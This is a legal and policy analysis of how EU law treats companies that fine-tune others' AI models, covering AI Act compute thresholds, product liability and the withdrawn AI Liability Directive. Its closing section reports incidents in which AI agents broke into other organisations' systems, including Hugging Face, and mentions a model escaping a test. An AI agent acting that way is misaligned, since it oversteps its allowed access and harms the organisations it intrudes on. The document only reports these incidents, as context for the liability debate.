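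One could also reply that one third is only an indicator. Removing the safeguards from a model with systemic risk might significantly change that risk with hardly any compute, and the Commission could treat whoever did it as a provider on that basis. But companies have good reason to rely on the number. In its FAQ, the Commission tells them that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original compute. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, but contain no equivalent statement about the one-third threshold.

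The objection is most serious for models with systemic risk. A lower threshold for ordinary models would mostly produce more documentation and copyright summaries, which would do little about weakened safeguards, but the Article 55 duties would require a modifier to test the model and reduce any risks it finds. If the original developer offers fine-tuning only through an API, it can at least monitor what its customers do. It has much less control if it has published the weights, and someone could then remove the safeguards with so little compute that they would probably stay well below the threshold.

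### Other ways to regulate modifiers

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check for whether the modification introduces new risks or amplifies existing ones. They argue that a modifier's obligations should increase with the extent of the modification and with the likelihood and severity of harm. The original developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. If the parties keep a copy of the base model, they can give both versions the same input to check whether a fault comes from the modification.

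This would catch some dangerous changes that fall below a compute threshold. However, modifiers would need to examine risks even when they had used little compute, the kind of burden the Commission wanted to spare them. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance options for small and medium-sized firms, which would reduce that burden somewhat.

Williams and colleagues consider whether to regulate modifiers directly or to make the original developer responsible for limiting the risks. Ideally, they would regulate a modifier only if it is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and regulating both it and the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. Such a modifier might have to register, test its model or show that the model stays within the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Regulators could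 then act directly against dangerous modifications. But there are probably thousands of modifiers, and many lack the information or access needed to find and fix problems in the underlying model.

Alternatively, the law could require original developers to test how modifications might increase risk, monitor fine-tuning through their APIs and cut off customers who compromise safeguards. For example, a developer might have to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, or carry out extra checks before allowing it. Few modifiers would then reach the Commission's one-third threshold without the developer's knowledge. This approach would keep the number of regulated companies small, but developers cannot predict every modification and might forbid harmless ones to be safe. They would also struggle to enforce such limits after publishing a model's weights.

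Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. They also recommend that any regulation of original developers include some duties to limit the risks from modification. They would add targeted duties for modifiers if modifiers could still raise risk to unacceptable levels. The Commission's high threshold is broadly consistent with this approach, since it leaves most responsibility with the original developers. But the guidelines do not clearly specify which modifications those developers should prepare for.

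### Enforcement so far

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. As of early December 2026, no enforcement action against a downstream modifier appears to be public.

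That is not surprising if few modifications reach the threshold. The authorities might also struggle to identify those that do, because the test relies on companies' own estimates of their compute. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including how much compute they use.

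## Who pays when a modified AI product causes harm

A company can stay far below the one-third threshold for general-purpose models and still have to compensate people injured by its product. The European Commission's guidelines, which contain the threshold, "are not applicable to other Union laws, including on liability". Recital 9 of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also preserves consumers' compensation rights under product liability law. The company in the running example used less than 0.01% of the original training compute, but if its home assistant starts a fire, whether it must pay depends on the Product Liability Directive, which has no compute threshold.

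### Selling a product built on someone else's model

Software is a product under Article 4 of the European Union's directive. Recital 13 explains that this applies whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. The recital also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software".

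How to classify a model's weights is unclear. Like source code, they do nothing until other software runs them, but they largely determine how the finished product behaves. Their classification matters less once a company has built the model into a usable product, because a component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it.

The company in the example developed the home assistant and sells it under its own name, so it is the manufacturer by the ordinary definition, regardless of whether or how much it modified the model. It is also liable for defective components that it chose to integrate. If the fire results from a flaw in the model's original training, the company must pay even if its fine-tuning had nothing to do with the flaw.

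The injured person may also be able to claim from the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Each firm would then be liable for the whole sum, and whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other under national law. The developer has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the home assistant's design or from instructions the company gave the developer. A contract between the two firms cannot reduce the victim's compensation, but if the developer is a small software firm, the company that integrates its software may agree not to seek reimbursement from it.

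### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2) of the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer.

Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification in two ways. If product safety law already has a test for the product in question, that test applies. Otherwise a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

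- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It makes the product riskier, or dangerous in a new or different way.

For a high-risk AI system, a court might well use the AI Act's test, which does not require an increase in risk. The company's answer to the first of its three questions would then carry over to the third. For consumer products, recital 39 of the European Union's directive points to the general product safety regulation. The recital's fallback test is also looser than the article's, since it would count a change that only alters the product's intended functions. As with the AI Act, the article's wording should prevail over the recital's.

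Suppose a reseller buys the finished home assistant and fine-tunes it to understand a regional dialect. This changes how the assistant performs, but it is probably not a substantial modification unless it also makes the assistant less safe. If the reseller instead trains the assistant to operate gas cookers, which the original company never considered, the reseller has created a new hazard and becomes a manufacturer. The amount of training is irrelevant in both cases, and even a short training run could be a substantial modification if it weakened the assistant's safeguards. If the reseller put its own brand on the product, it would be a manufacturer regardless of what it had changed.

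The condition about control is harder to apply to software. A manufacturer controls a modification if it carries it out, authorises it or consents to it, but the definition also mentions the ability to supply updates. Read literally, a vendor that can still update its product would control it even after someone else had altered it without permission, and Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to connected software. Recital 39 refers instead to whether the modification itself was outside the manufacturer's control, which seems a more sensible test.

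The licence for a published model usually permits changes. If that permission counts as consent, the developer might be liable for modifications by people it has never heard of. Recital 18 suggests a narrower view of consent, at least for components: a manufacturer does not consent to their integration merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But an express licence to modify goes further, and courts will have to decide whether it amounts to consent.

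### Defects the modifier did not cause

A modifier that becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2) is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification". This defence works well for physical goods. For example, a firm that replaces the motor of an electric bicycle can show that the brakes failed for unrelated reasons.

Separating the modified and unmodified parts of a fine-tuned model is harder, because further training can alter behaviour that the modifier never meant to change, and even a small adapter can influence every answer. A reseller that had retrained the assistant would therefore struggle to show that a dangerous command came from an unaffected part. If it had kept a copy of the original model, as Hacker and Holweg recommend, it could help its case by showing that both versions respond to the same input in the same dangerous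 way. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this as proof about a "part" of the product.

A company that builds its own product on a downloaded model cannot use the defence, because its liability does not come from Article 8(2). In this respect, the company in the example is worse off than the reseller.

The original manufacturer does not drop out when somebody else modifies its product. Under the AI Act, a new provider replaces the old one for the system in question, but the Product Liability Directive has no such rule. The original manufacturer normally has to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect results from any of the following within its control:

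- software, including updates
- a digital service on which the product depends
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

The vendor of a home assistant that receives regular updates could therefore remain liable for years. The Directive does not require the vendor to issue updates, but the vendor may have to pay for harm that a missing safety update would have prevented. It is not liable on this ground if the owner failed to install an update the vendor had supplied.

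Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to learn and develop unexpected behaviour after release should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the learning amounts to a substantial modification, the law treats the product as newly released at that moment. Claims normally expire ten years after a product's release, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. The new rules would presumably also cover an older product that someone substantially modifies and supplies after the Directive begins to apply.

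### Open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes this as software whose source code anyone may run, copy, study, change and redistribute. Uploading it to a public repository does not normally count as supplying it commercially. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

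If volunteers or a university released the model in the example on these terms, a victim of the fire could claim compensation from the company but not from the model's developers. Recital 15 states explicitly that a firm that integrates such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software. The company would have to pay all the compensation itself.

The outcome is less clear if a large technology firm published the weights for free. The Directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, and a firm may release a model to attract customers to its paid services. The firm might also fall outside the exemption because its licence restricts certain uses, or because it published the weights but not the code and data behind them.

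### Proving the case

A household could find it nearly impossible to prove that a language model was defective and caused the damage, so the Directive helps claimants obtain evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from the material it holds. Judges can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

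The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of such complexity and adds that claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The defendant may rebut any of the presumptions.

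The rule on safety requirements connects liability to the AI Act. Recital 46 gives the example of a product without the logging that the law requires. A firm might unknowingly turn a home assistant into a high-risk safety device, and so fail to set up the required logging and risk management. Once the high-risk rules apply to such products, someone injured by a gas explosion could use that failure to establish a presumption that the device was defective. A firm unaware of Article 25 could therefore face both fines and damages.

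### The fire and the rejected applicant

Suppose the home assistant misunderstands a request to dim the lights and switches on an electric heater that has clothes drying on it. The resulting fire burns a resident and destroys part of the flat. The resident could argue that this was an obvious malfunction. The company might reply that nobody should dry clothes on a heater. But foreseeable use includes some careless behaviour, and a warning in the manual does not make an unsafe product safe. At most, the court might reduce the award because the resident was partly at fault.

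| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Burns, and medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Furniture, or a laptop used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Tools used only for work | No |
| Family photos | Yes, but there may be no material loss if a free backup exists |
| Client files | No |
| The home assistant itself | No |
| The heater | Yes, unless its manufacturer integrated the assistant or consented to this |
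| A rejected job applicant's lost salary | No |

The entry on the heater reflects a rule about components. Under Recital 17, a voice assistant service that controls another product can be a component of that product. If the heater had been sold with the assistant built in, the heater's manufacturer too would be liable for the fire, but the victim could not claim for the heater itself. A manufacturer that only made its heater compatible with the assistant would not be liable on this basis.

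The ranking tool is different because an unfair ranking does not normally injure anyone or damage their property. Under recital 24, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not create liability by themselves. An applicant the tool wrongly ranks last therefore has no claim under the Directive, even though the AI Act treats the tool as high-risk and the home assistant as an ordinary product.

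The exclusion of financial losses also matters for AI agents that act on their users' behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand would be liable if a defect injured someone or destroyed private data, but the Directive gives the customer no claim for money the agent lost.

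### Which countries have adopted the new rules

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law, and many appeared likely to miss the deadline. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary had adopted its law, in December 2025. Another thirteen countries were working on theirs, and the remaining thirteen, including France, Spain and Poland, had taken no meaningful public steps.

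Germany has since joined Hungary. According to the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), this is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law on 8 October 2026 and that it was published on 27 October. Austria was much further behind. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in late October, but on 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill on the parliament's website.

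A directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, a victim there would have to rely on the existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible. Older laws may leave unclear whether software is a product.

National laws will also differ somewhat, although the Directive generally forbids countries to go above or below its level of protection. Faegre Drinker notes that the Swedish and Finnish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the rule. Finland also decided not to let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, an exception the Directive allows countries to keep. This could be important for AI, because developers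 often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people like the rejected applicant. It covered claims based on fault, in which the victim must show that somebody failed to take proper care. Each country would have kept its own rules on what counts as fault and which losses are compensated, but two changes would have made such claims easier to prove.

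Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. The order could have applied to the provider, the firm using the system, or a company that had taken on the provider's duties by modifying it. If a defendant had refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

The proposal also included a presumption of causation. The claimant would have had to establish the defendant's fault, show that this fault had probably influenced the system's output, and prove that the output led to the damage. The court could then have presumed the link between the fault and the output, which is the hardest part to prove when no one can trace how a model reached its answer. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. For systems not classed as high-risk, it would have applied only where the court considered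 the link excessively difficult to prove.

These rules would have given the applicant a way to find out whether the company had tested its fine-tuned model for bias and whether a customer had later altered the scoring. They would not have guaranteed compensation, because an employer could still have argued that it would have hired someone else.

The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. It formally withdrew the proposal in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, presents the decision as part of the Commission's wider effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

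National law therefore still governs these claims. The Product Liability Directive preserves claims based on contract, or on grounds other than a defective product, as well as rights under data protection law. An applicant who suspects discrimination can also rely on EU equality law, which requires the employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it. This shift in the burden of proof doesn't help someone whom the tool ranked badly for no discernible reason. Businesses also depend on national law, because only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive.

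The boundary between fault-based and product liability claims is uncertain in places. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker said it was unsettled whether victims in Germany could still bring fault-based claims alongside the new product liability rules.

### The dispute over new liability rules

Members of the European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had gained access to other organisations' systems. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing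 and development of AI.

The charger example is weaker than her point about testing, because the Product Liability Directive already covers AI products that cause that sort of harm. A manufacturer is not liable under the Directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so a model that escapes from a test may fall outside it. The victim of a hack is also likely to be a company, or to have lost only money, and the Directive covers neither case. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of Parliament were concerned that such experiments leave people and European businesses without full protection. They include the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, who spoke to Jahangir about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of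 assigning responsibility along the AI value chain.

As more companies alter an AI system before it reaches the public, it becomes harder for an outsider to know which of them made the mistake, so a right to obtain evidence would be more useful.

On the other side, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. The high-risk rules for recruitment begin only in December 2027, and no court has yet applied the new product liability rules. Legislators would be adding rules before they knew where the existing ones fell short, and companies that adapt models would have to work out their position under another test. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has also repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient to address the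 risks from autonomous agents, according to Jahangir.

This is a good argument for waiting, but the AI Act cannot replace liability rules. It may prevent harm, and its fines may deter careless companies, but it does not compensate the people they harm. Kokalari's case would be stronger if it also relied on the Product Liability Directive and national courts. Those who want new rules have mostly spoken about the large developers whose agents caused the recent incidents. A revived directive would also need to settle how far a company that fine-tunes someone else's model should be responsible for what the model does.
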